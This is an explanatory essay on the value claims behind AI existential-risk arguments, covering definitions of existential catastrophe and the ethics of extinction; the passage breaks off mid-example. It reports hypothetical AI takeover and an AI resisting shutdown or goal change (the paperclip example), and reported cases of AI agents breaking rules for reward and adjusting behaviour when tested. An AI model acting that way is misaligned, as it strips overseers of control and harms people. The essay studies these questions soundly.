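# Does advanced AI threaten human values? The value claims behind arguments for existential risk

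## What does an existential-risk argument about AI claim, and where do values enter?

An existential-risk argument about artificial intelligence (AI) concludes that advanced AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control of its own future, and that people should make a serious effort to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and hundreds of researchers and public figures have since endorsed the conclusion. Most of the dispute is about whether such systems will exist, how soon, and whether their makers could control them. These are forecasts, and a forecast alone cannot show that an outcome would be bad. The argument also needs a value claim, which is a claim about what is good, bad or worth preserving.

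Superintelligence, in this debate, means an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, among which Bostrom counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, because it did only one thing well, and also companies and the scientific community, which he thought too loosely joined to count as single minds. The definition does not require consciousness. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the argument needs only systems that are very good at tasks useful for gaining power, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better word. The wording matters because a reader who hears "general wisdom" may assume that a wise mind would also be kind, which would rule out the danger by definition. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoided that reading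 by using "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Small cases already exist, such as a system described by Bales and colleagues that engineers rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. It steered in circles collecting points instead of racing to win. Another system learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters and kept picking them up where there were no monsters. Misalignment is measured against somebody's intentions, which can be bad. An AI that served only its creators at everyone else's expense, a risk Bostrom raised in 2003, would still be aligned with them, and a misaligned AI could in principle do something better than its makers asked for.

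Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Happiness is the usual example, and money is the usual example of a mere means. AI researchers draw a parallel distinction among goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains a final goal as what an agent ultimately aims at, and an instrumental goal as a step towards it. But a machine can have a final goal that has no final value.

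### Three uses of "values"

Writers on AI use the word "values" for at least three things. An AI's values are the goals or preferences that guide its behaviour, whether or not they are good. Human values are what people actually care about, which a survey could record. The third meaning is what is good, which a person or a whole society can be mistaken about.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains the first two uses. It describes making as many paperclips as possible as the "overall goal or value" of an imagined machine, and it presents the alignment problem as that of making the values behind AI actions match human values. Neither use is a problem by itself, but problems arise when someone draws a conclusion about what is good from premises about what machines and people want. Saying that an AI does not share human values means that its goals differ from people's. To conclude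 that the result would be bad, one must also assume that the things people care about are good, or at least that losing them would be bad.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts the risk, combined all three kinds of claim in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. She did not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values, like killing all humans is not right". The quoted words contain a prediction about a machine's goals, a report of what people care about, and a moral judgement that hardly anyone would dispute and that could be true even if the prediction were false.

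Some philosophers deny that anything is good independently of what anyone cares about. For them, "what is in fact good" might mean what people would care about after long and well-informed reflection, which can still differ from what they care about now. Bostrom relied on that difference in 2003 when he proposed asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence.

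### The argument in six steps

The standard argument, with each step marked by kind, runs:

1. It is possible to build superintelligence. (Prediction)
2. A superintelligence may escape human control. (Prediction)
3. Its goals may conflict with human survival or human power. (Prediction)
4. It would then kill or disempower humanity. (Prediction)
5. That would be an enormous loss. (Value claim)
6. So preventing it deserves high priority. (Mixture)

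Step 3 concerns only what the machine pursues, but it is easy to mistake for a value claim because people often phrase it in terms of an AI's "values". It assumes that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes explicit. The usual defence of that assumption is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Philosophers dispute this thesis. For step 2, Bales and colleagues give three ways in which AI systems might come to hold great power: they could outthink people, they could outnumber them (software is easy to copy), or people could hand power over because the systems are useful.

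By late 2026 the first three steps have become practical questions. In August OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. It also cites OpenAI's documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra to support a second worry, that leading systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour. Meanwhile, there is pressure to go faster. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump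 has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think that a race between the United States and China could end with neither in control. Experts still disagree widely about how likely any of this is, and incidents of this kind are evidence only about the predictions, not about how much would be lost.

### What the paperclip maximiser leaves out

Bostrom's best-known example combines these predictions. In the 2003 version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in a superintelligence's goal system, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

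The machine comes into conflict with people, without any hostility toward them, because of what Bostrom in 2012 called instrumental convergence: some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. He listed five such intermediate goals. The machine has a reason to stay on, because it makes no more paperclips once switched off, and a reason to protect its present goal, because it would make fewer if someone reprogrammed it to make staplers. Greater intelligence, better technology and more raw material would also help it make more paperclips. People might interfere, and their bodies are raw material too. A modest goal might not help much. A machine whose goal was to make only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32, as long as checking did not use up anything else it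 valued.

Bales and colleagues review several serious doubts about this reasoning. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not control the goals of its improved successor. Ben Goertzel objects that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, which human intentions and training will constrain, not the whole range of possible goals. Bales and colleagues treat the matter as unsettled.

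Suppose an AI does fill the world with paperclips. That statement describes only how matter is arranged. Calling the outcome a catastrophe also assumes that paperclips are worth next to nothing and that what they replaced was worth a great deal. Almost nobody would deny either claim, so the example is vivid and the extra premise is easy to miss.

The premise becomes visible if only the machine's goal changes. Suppose it turns the same matter into computers that run billions of contented, curious minds. (Bostrom lists simulated lives and civilisations among the things a superintelligence could make out of raw resources.) Steps 1 to 4 still hold: the machine escaped control, it pursued something people did not want, and the people are dead. Some readers will think this just as bad as the paperclips. Others will think it a monstrous crime that still left something of worth, and a few will think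 the universe is better off. Because the story fixes all the facts, these readers are disagreeing about values.

Stephen Hawking's comparison, which Rendall and colleagues quote, raises the same difficulty. He said that a person in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, too bad for the ants. The comparison illustrates harm without malice well, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to go on to step 5, because many people think the power station is worth the anthill. To explain why humanity's case is different, one has to say what human beings have, or are, that would make their loss so much worse.

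Loss can also occur without death. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions a "false utopia", a world that people might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Whether it counts as a disaster depends entirely on what flourishing requires.

Step 5 therefore covers claims of very different strength. Nearly every moral outlook implies that killing eight billion people would be terrible, and this claim needs no theory about the far future. "Enormous" often includes further losses, such as everyone who would have lived later, or knowledge and art that nobody would continue. Counting disempowerment as an enormous loss needs a separate defence, since people could lose control of the world and still live long and comfortable lives.

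### Same forecasts, different conclusions

Some published versions of the argument leave step 5 unstated. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the case in five stages: it is hard to specify what people want from an AI; the AI will probably adopt instrumental goals; its abilities may grow very fast; it will resist correction; and people will find it virtually impossible to regain control. The last stage is a prediction, and the summary doesn't state that this outcome would be bad. The omission is perhaps reasonable, since they propose to understand existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction.

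The first five premises in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, run from the feasibility of building capable, strategically aware systems that can plan by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. A separate sixth premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation. Other definitions exist. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, also lists disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

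Carlsmith also describes how someone could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth. They might believe that intelligent systems eventually converge on the same goals, perhaps because those goals are right, though he thinks their being right is a bad reason to expect convergence. Or they might expect the systems that took over to be conscious, to enjoy their existence, to get what they want, or to share enough human goals to produce a decent future. He does not explore these possibilities far, but he does narrow the premise. He objects to disempowerment that nobody chose, so on his view a takeover is bad partly because of how it happens. He allows that sharing power with AI might turn out to be the right path if people chose it deliberately and with full knowledge.

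His report gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The first four are 65, 80, 40 and 65 per cent, which multiply to about 13.5 per cent. Including the last two brought his overall estimate to about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The sixth premise is multiplied in like the others, so doubts about worth lower the final figure just as doubts about engineering do. Two readers could agree that there is a 10 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment, and both expect the machines that take over to be conscious and content. One might be 90 per cent sure that this would still be an existential catastrophe. The other might think the machines' lives would largely make up for what people lost, and be only 10 per cent sure. The first would put the risk at 9 per cent and the second at 1 per cent, even though they agree about what is likely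 to happen.

Publicly quoted probabilities of AI catastrophe usually combine a forecast with a value judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform humans at all tasks would lead to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 per cent. Because "extremely bad" and "wrong" are value judgements, a researcher who expected machines to replace people and did not mind would give a low number, as would one who thought replacement impossible. The survey figure does not distinguish between them.

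Much disagreement about AI risk has nothing to do with what is valuable. *Why They Disagree* (2025) labels each premise in opinions about AI risk as factual, definitional or evaluative. In its reconstruction of the investor Marc Andreessen's case against existential risk, one premise labelled evaluative, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, is a standard for evidence. As reconstructed, Andreessen objects that the predictions are unfalsifiable and contradict one another, and he could do so while caring about human survival as much as anyone.

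Step 6 is a mixture because a priority depends on how likely the loss is, how large it is, what would reduce the risk, and what people would have to give up. The best-known public statement on the subject, which hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023, contains only this step: reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't explain what would make extinction bad or how bad it would be, which helped people with different reasons to sign it. People who accept the first five steps can still disagree about what to do. In 2003 Bostrom believed that a badly designed superintelligence could destroy everything people care about, but that a well-designed one could end disease and ageing and help to avert other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if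 people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

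## Can existential catastrophe be defined without saying what is valuable?

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, premature human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction seems to be a plain biological fact, but judging whether most of the future's value has been lost requires a view about what is valuable. Philosophers have proposed several definitions since 2002, and the choice between them affects the argument about AI. If an existential catastrophe is a huge loss by definition, anyone who calls an AI takeover an existential catastrophe is already claiming that it would be a huge loss. That claim needs a separate argument if the term covers only extinction.

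### Potential for what?

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The value judgement is mostly in the word "potential". People have the potential to cure every disease, but also to torture one another for a million years. Losing the ability to do the latter would not be a catastrophe, so "potential" has to mean potential for something good.

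Bostrom sorted the possible disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, a condition in which our descendants or successors have capacities far beyond the present human range. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses the things we value. He admitted that we can't identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Many living people badly want not to die and would like to become posthuman, and Bostrom left open whether a desirable future must include as many of them as possible. If it must, even a smooth arrival at a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost everyone now alive would have died before then.

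In the 2002 paper, even the definition of a bang depended on the judgement that being alive is not worse than not existing. Bostrom mentioned the Greek myth in which Silenus tells King Midas that not existing is better than living. If that were true, Bostrom thought, a collective decision to die out should not count as an existential disaster.

Eleven years later he changed both the wording and that assumption. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept extinction in the definition, now with the word "premature", and rewrote the other half to cover a drastic and permanent loss of "potential for desirable future development". The new word "desirable" states openly what "potential" had left unsaid. The paper also has four new classes, which depend on the idea of technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum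 that is feasible:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Bostrom regarded extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive classes, and flawed realisation and ruination as normative ones. He concluded that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept and compared it to "democracy". We can tell without a value judgement that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but some cases can't be classified without one. He also stopped requiring that extinction be bad. Premature extinction now counted as an existential catastrophe even if it was relatively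 benign under some theories of value, and one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

The descriptive classes still reflect a view about what matters, because Bostrom chose technological maturity as the standard on the grounds that a mature civilisation could produce things of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Under his classification, a humanity that lived contentedly for a million years with technology slightly better than today's would have suffered an existential catastrophe called "plateauing". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that such definitions make posthuman futures obligatory when they should be merely possible. It also objects that the threshold excludes genocides and world wars, since humanity as a whole could recover from them. Bostrom partly answered the second objection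 in 2002, when he wrote that calling a disaster endurable does not mean that it is acceptable or not very serious. The first is harder to answer, because someone who sees nothing wrong with remaining human will deny that plateauing is a catastrophe, and facts about technology will not settle the disagreement.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is the shortest of the well-known definitions. Ord left out extinction because it would also destroy that potential. He also left out "desirable", but he still uses value terms to explain the definition. Losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a lasting dystopia with "little or no value".

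### From potential to expected value

The definitions above are hard to apply when humanity's potential shrinks without disappearing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagined a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Denying that this is an existential catastrophe would be odd, since we should try to avoid it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But if humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent, so calling it an existential catastrophe would also be odd.

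Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The regime's arrival is then a catastrophe even if people eventually escape. The escape is a separate event, an "existential eucatastrophe", which greatly raises expected value. This definition depends on what counts as value, which they explain as whatever we care about and want in the world. They don't distinguish what people care about from what is good, or specify who "we" are.

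The most detailed study of these choices is *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Greaves starts with the simplest proposal, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and rejects it. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition needs the word "premature". The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be bad if our descendants evolve into another species, so Greaves replaces "human species" with "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to have experiences that feel good or bad.

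Her third reason is that even the repaired version leaves out disasters that worry people for similar reasons. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level forever. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the earth can support. Humanity survives in all three cases, but the total well-being of everyone who will ever live falls enormously.

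Greaves therefore uses extinction as a yardstick. An existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She measures the value of humanity's future as the difference between what we can expect now and what we could expect if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event counts if it destroys a large enough fraction of that difference. In symbols, with *V* for value, *C* for the event and *X* for immediate painless extinction, the condition is:

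E(*V*) − E(*V* given *C*) > α × [E(*V*) − E(*V* given *X*)]

Here E means expected value and α is the fraction. She suggests that either 90 or 50 per cent would be a reasonable choice for α.

### The dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch

Greaves then asks what "potential" could mean in the definitions by Bostrom and Ord, and tests the answers on a case like the one above. In this case, a global dictatorship takes over, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 per cent chance that somebody will overthrow it.

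Suppose that a free future is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 5, and immediate extinction 0. Suppose also that a free future was certain before the takeover.

One reading defines potential as the value of the best future still possible. The best possible future was worth 100 before the takeover and is still worth 100 afterwards, because the dictatorship might fall. On this reading no potential has been lost, and Greaves takes this to show that the reading is wrong. She also objects that perhaps no future ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom.

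Another reading equates potential with expected value. After the takeover, that value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95, a fall of about 94 per cent. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is a loss of 50 or 90 per cent.

Potential could also mean the value we should expect if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading, since many of the feared scenarios are disasters because people will not act well. If everyone in the example did the best thing available, the dictators would presumably step down, and humanity's potential would again be close to 100. She concludes that a sensible definition in terms of potential is equivalent to one in terms of expected value, and that talking about expected value directly is less confusing.

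Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on how much value one assigns to life under the dictatorship. With the same events and probabilities, if someone thinks that life would be worth 60, because people would be safe and comfortable and would have little interest in politics, the expected value after the takeover is 60.4. The loss is then about 40 per cent, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe on either threshold.

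Using extinction as the benchmark is itself a value judgement. Greaves acknowledges that her approach picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some people deny. Suppose someone thinks that the good and the bad in humanity's future almost cancel out, so that it is worth 1 unit of value rather than 100. With a threshold of 90 per cent, any event that permanently destroyed slightly more than 0.9 units would count as an existential catastrophe, although the loss would be small. Greaves says that people with such views would need a different benchmark, and that the right one would depend on why they think extinction is not very bad.

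The definition also involves choices about probability and causation. If a catastrophe is any event that actually leads to an enormous loss, then helping somebody across the road could be one, since it might change who is later born and so lead to a dictatorship a century later. Using expected value avoids this problem, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship. Greaves also describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, they should expect a much worse future, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the regime took over. She therefore asks what difference an event would make to the future, not how pessimistic we should become on learning of it.

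### Could a purely descriptive definition work?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a definition without evaluative words might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. A descriptive definition might also give different results when people disagree about values.

Greaves is not convinced by either point. Scientists can study a particular event, such as a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship, in neutral terms even if the general concept is evaluative. Under a descriptive definition, people can agree about which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, while under an evaluative one they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible and disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either. The only purely descriptive definitions she knows of are those in terms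 of premature extinction, which she considers too narrow.

She does see a use for adding some descriptive content. In one of her examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in constant torment and have no descendants. After 2200, life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. No realistic threat looks like that, so she thinks it reasonable to focus on realistic cases by requiring that the loss be permanent. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". But anyone who adds such wording relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter, and someone with different beliefs may find that it picks out the wrong ones.

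The only way to define existential catastrophe without value words is to limit it to extinction. Forecasts alone can then show that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, but showing that this would be bad takes a separate argument. Greaves's definition makes that separate argument unnecessary, but showing that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe then requires saying how valuable the world after it would be. Mixing the two definitions can lead to mistakes. For example, someone might estimate the probability of extinction and treat it as the probability of losing almost everything of value, which assumes that extinction would cause that loss.

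### Who counts as "humanity"?

"Extinction" seems descriptive only if everyone agrees on who must die out. In ordinary speech, human extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* are left, but the definitions above use "humanity" more broadly.

Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Ord, quoted in Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, says the word should include any "new kinds of moral agents" that we create. Greaves counts only beings that are both intelligent and sentient.

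The defence of these broad meanings is that a definition tied to *Homo sapiens* would class a gradual and welcome transformation with an asteroid strike. If our descendants evolved so far that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, biologists might say that *Homo sapiens* had ended, even if nobody had died early or lost anything they cared about. Bostrom argues that we have no reason to think the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value. The same applies if people change themselves with technology, and he suggests that permanently preventing such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

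But the broad definitions also include beings that replace us by force. Suppose an AI kills every human being and then runs a scientifically advanced civilisation of its own. Whether humanity has gone extinct depends on the definition and on what the AI is like:

| The surviving AI | Humanity as *Homo sapiens* | Humanity as intelligent life | Humanity including new moral agents | Humanity as intelligent and sentient life |
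|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent, but neither sentient nor a moral agent | Extinct | Survives | Extinct | Extinct |
| Intelligent and sentient, but not a moral agent | Extinct | Survives | Extinct | Survives |
| Intelligent, sentient and a moral agent | Extinct | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Bostrom did not apply his own definition consistently in 2002. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs", meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life. His example was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. But that machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so strictly the example belongs among the "shrieks", where he also listed flawed superintelligence.

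Under the 2013 classification, an AI that killed all human beings could still cause an existential catastrophe, as a flawed realisation. Bostrom gives the example of machines that replace biological intelligence but have no consciousness, leaving a wealthy and capable civilisation with arguably nobody to enjoy it. Calling this outcome a catastrophe requires a judgement about what the machines' civilisation is worth. Under the broad meaning of "humanity", these deaths therefore fall into a class that Bostrom called normative instead of one he called descriptive.

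Greaves accepts an implication of this kind. She says that AI replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. In a footnote, she adds that takeover by a non-sentient AI need not be one either, if the AI went on to create many beings with good lives. Whether such successors would be good is a separate dispute, but under her definition an AI could kill everyone without causing an existential catastrophe.

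### Could an AI be one of us?

Sauchelli starts from a different reason for caring about humanity, which is that its survival is our survival. Who "we" are then depends on what kind of thing a person is, and philosophers disagree about this too.

Animalism is the view that each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. The psychological approach is the view that each of us is a mind or self, which the organism normally supports. Supporters of the psychological approach often appeal to an imagined brain transplant. Many people think that if your brain, with your memories and character, were moved into another body, you would go with it. In the opposite case, machines keep an organism alive after all mental life has ended, and the animal seems to remain without the person.

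Animalism implies that no non-biological AI could be one of us, so if such systems took over and wiped out *Homo sapiens*, we would be extinct. Strict animalism also excludes our evolved descendants. Sauchelli considers widening it to cover any living organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, for example by ancestry and culture. Even the wider version has an implication that many people would reject. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, even if the replacement worked perfectly and everyone remembered their earlier lives.

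On the psychological approach, some AIs could be among "us", depending on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, an ordinary digital system could not qualify, although a partly biological one might. Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by the material it is made of. If that is true, a digital system with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity could qualify. Sauchelli imagines an engineered pandemic that kills every *Homo sapiens* but leaves such systems, which did not cause it. A functionalist might have reason to think this better for humanity than a pandemic that left no one at all. If the systems themselves killed every *Homo sapiens*, it might still be a catastrophe without being the extinction of all of "us".

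Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems are the same kind of thing as us, since it is unclear whether digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness. They could still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do. Being the same kind of thing as a person is also different from continuing a particular person's life. If a digital copy of your mind kept your memories and plans, the psychological approach might imply that you had survived. A newly built AI has no such connection to anyone who died, so even if it were the same kind of thing as us, its survival would not be the survival of any existing person.

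Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because people may care that human bodies are the ones that continue and achieve things. Sauchelli replies that she has not explained why this kinship should matter enough to guide important choices. Sauchelli may be asking too much, since people often care about their own family or culture without a reason that would satisfy an outsider. But Finneron-Burns's definition is no more neutral than the broader ones, because it is meant to capture what we value about humanity.

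The main objection to the broad definitions is that they hide this disagreement. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that half of the AIs that might do so would be sentient. The risk of human extinction from this cause is then 10 per cent in the ordinary sense, about 5 per cent if "humanity" means intelligent and sentient life, and close to zero if it means intelligent life. A reader who sees only one of these figures, labelled "extinction", can't tell which definition was used. Similarly, among people who say they want to prevent human extinction, some may want human beings to live, while others would be satisfied with worthy successors.

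Defenders can reply that any technical term may mislead people who don't know its definition, and Greaves says the main requirement is to be clear about which definition is in use. But the defence from evolution supports including descendants whom people choose to have or become. It doesn't by itself support including a machine that kills them, and a definition could include such descendants without including the machine. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" where possible, because they expect everyone to understand it. However, their simple definition of extinction is the end of "our descendants", and it doesn't specify whether an AI could be a descendant.

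## Why would human extinction caused by AI be bad?

Suppose an AI causes the death of every human being, and nothing that survives has moral status, meaning interests that count morally for their own sake. This excludes cases where worthy successors replace us. Nearly everyone agrees that this would be bad at least because people would suffer or die prematurely. They disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason.

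Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than an equal number of ordinary deaths has to explain why it matters that others live on.

### Going extinct and being extinct

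Going extinct is the process in which the last people die. Being extinct is the state of the world afterwards. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead: a person might dread the pain of dying without minding the thought of no longer existing, or might dread both. Views about human extinction fall into three groups, depending on what they imply about the state afterwards:

- Equivalence views: extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out causes suffering or early death. The absence of people afterwards is neither good nor bad.
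- Further-loss views: the absence of humanity afterwards is a loss in addition to the harm of dying out.
- Pro-extinctionism: a state without humanity would be better than its continued existence, even if the process of getting there would be terrible.

Imagine a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Supporters of all three positions can agree that it gets worse with every death, until the last person dies. On an equivalence view, nothing else that matters morally happens at that point. On a further-loss view, things suddenly become much worse, and a pro-extinctionist thinks they begin to improve.

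### Three ways an AI could end humanity

Here are three scenarios in which AI causes human extinction. In a violent takeover, an AI attacks people with drones and engineered diseases while disabling their food supply, finance and government. In a painless case, it kills everyone at the same moment, without warning. In a persuasion case, it convinces people that having children is wrong, and the last of them die of old age about 120 years later.

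| | Violent takeover | Instant painless death | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Extremely bad | Extremely bad, if death harms those who die | Not bad, unless the last people suffer |
| Further-loss views | Extremely bad, with a further loss | Extremely bad, with a further loss | Very bad, even if nobody suffers |
| Pro-extinctionism | A terrible way to reach a better state | For most supporters, a wrongful way to reach a better state | Usually welcome |

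Almost everyone agrees that the killing in the violent takeover would be bad, but they disagree about the other cases. Whether painless extinction would be bad depends on an old dispute about death. The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death can't harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead we no longer exist to be harmed. Someone who accepts both this argument and an equivalence view has to conclude that instant, painless extinction would not be bad at all. Most philosophers reject the argument, usually because they think death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had. On that view, painless extinction would harm billions of people by depriving them of decades of life.

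The positions differ most clearly in the persuasion case. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". An equivalence theorist thinks that many people would each be making a permissible choice, and that extinction would be the result.

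That verdict assumes the persuasion is honest and the last people live well, and either assumption could be false. A superintelligence might manipulate people, and those who had wanted children would then have lost something important to them. The last generation would also grow old with nobody to look after them. David Benatar, the best-known living defender of pro-extinctionism, thinks their lives might be so miserable that creating some new people to ease the decline could be justified. He calls this "phased extinction".

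Knowing that humanity is about to end could itself cause suffering. In an ordinary disaster, people can take comfort in knowing that life will go on for others. Mary Shelley described the loss of that comfort in her novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else. Equivalence views can count this suffering, because it happens to people who are alive. An AI takeover that lasted months might therefore be much worse than a disaster that killed as many people but left survivors, even for someone who thinks that the empty world afterwards doesn't matter.

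### Must a loss be a loss for someone?

The usual defence of equivalence views starts from the idea that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian, took this position in 1967. He held a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. People who are never conceived don't miss being alive, so on this view nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result. Narveson thought morality requires us to make people happy but not to create more happy people, and he concluded that we have no duty to keep the human race going.

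The best-known objection is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) set out in *Reasons and Persons*. One of his examples is a risky energy policy that benefits people now but causes a disaster centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people the disaster kills would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was worse for none of them, yet there is clearly something wrong with choosing it. The same problem arises for a decision about AI whose bad effects begin in two hundred years.

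A defender of Narveson can give up the strict person-affecting view and still keep the conclusion about extinction. The energy example shows that whoever lives in the future should have a good life, but not that there should be anyone living then. We might have strong reasons to make a child's life go well if we have a child, but no reason to have one.

But this reply has a problem. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) compares two outcomes. In one, people keep being born, but all of them are miserable and nothing can ever improve their lives. In the other, humanity dies out peacefully. Extinction seems clearly better, but explaining why requires treating the creation of miserable people as bad, even though not creating them benefits nobody who exists anyway. If bad future lives make a future worse and good ones don't make it better, extinction would also be better than a wonderful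 future, since even a wonderful future will contain a few people whose lives are not worth living. An equivalence view would then become pro-extinctionism. One way to avoid this is to say that good lives can offset bad ones but otherwise give us no reason to create them. This requires explaining why good lives can offset something bad without being good additions themselves.

John Broome raised a different difficulty, which Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses as the "greediness objection". It concerns the idea that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. A small example shows the problem. Suppose that Ann is alive now, that Bob might live in the future, and that numbers measure how well their lives go:

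1. Extinction: Ann has 5, and Bob never exists.
2. Survival: Ann has 6, and Bob has 1.
3. A different kind of survival: Ann has 5, and Bob has 6.

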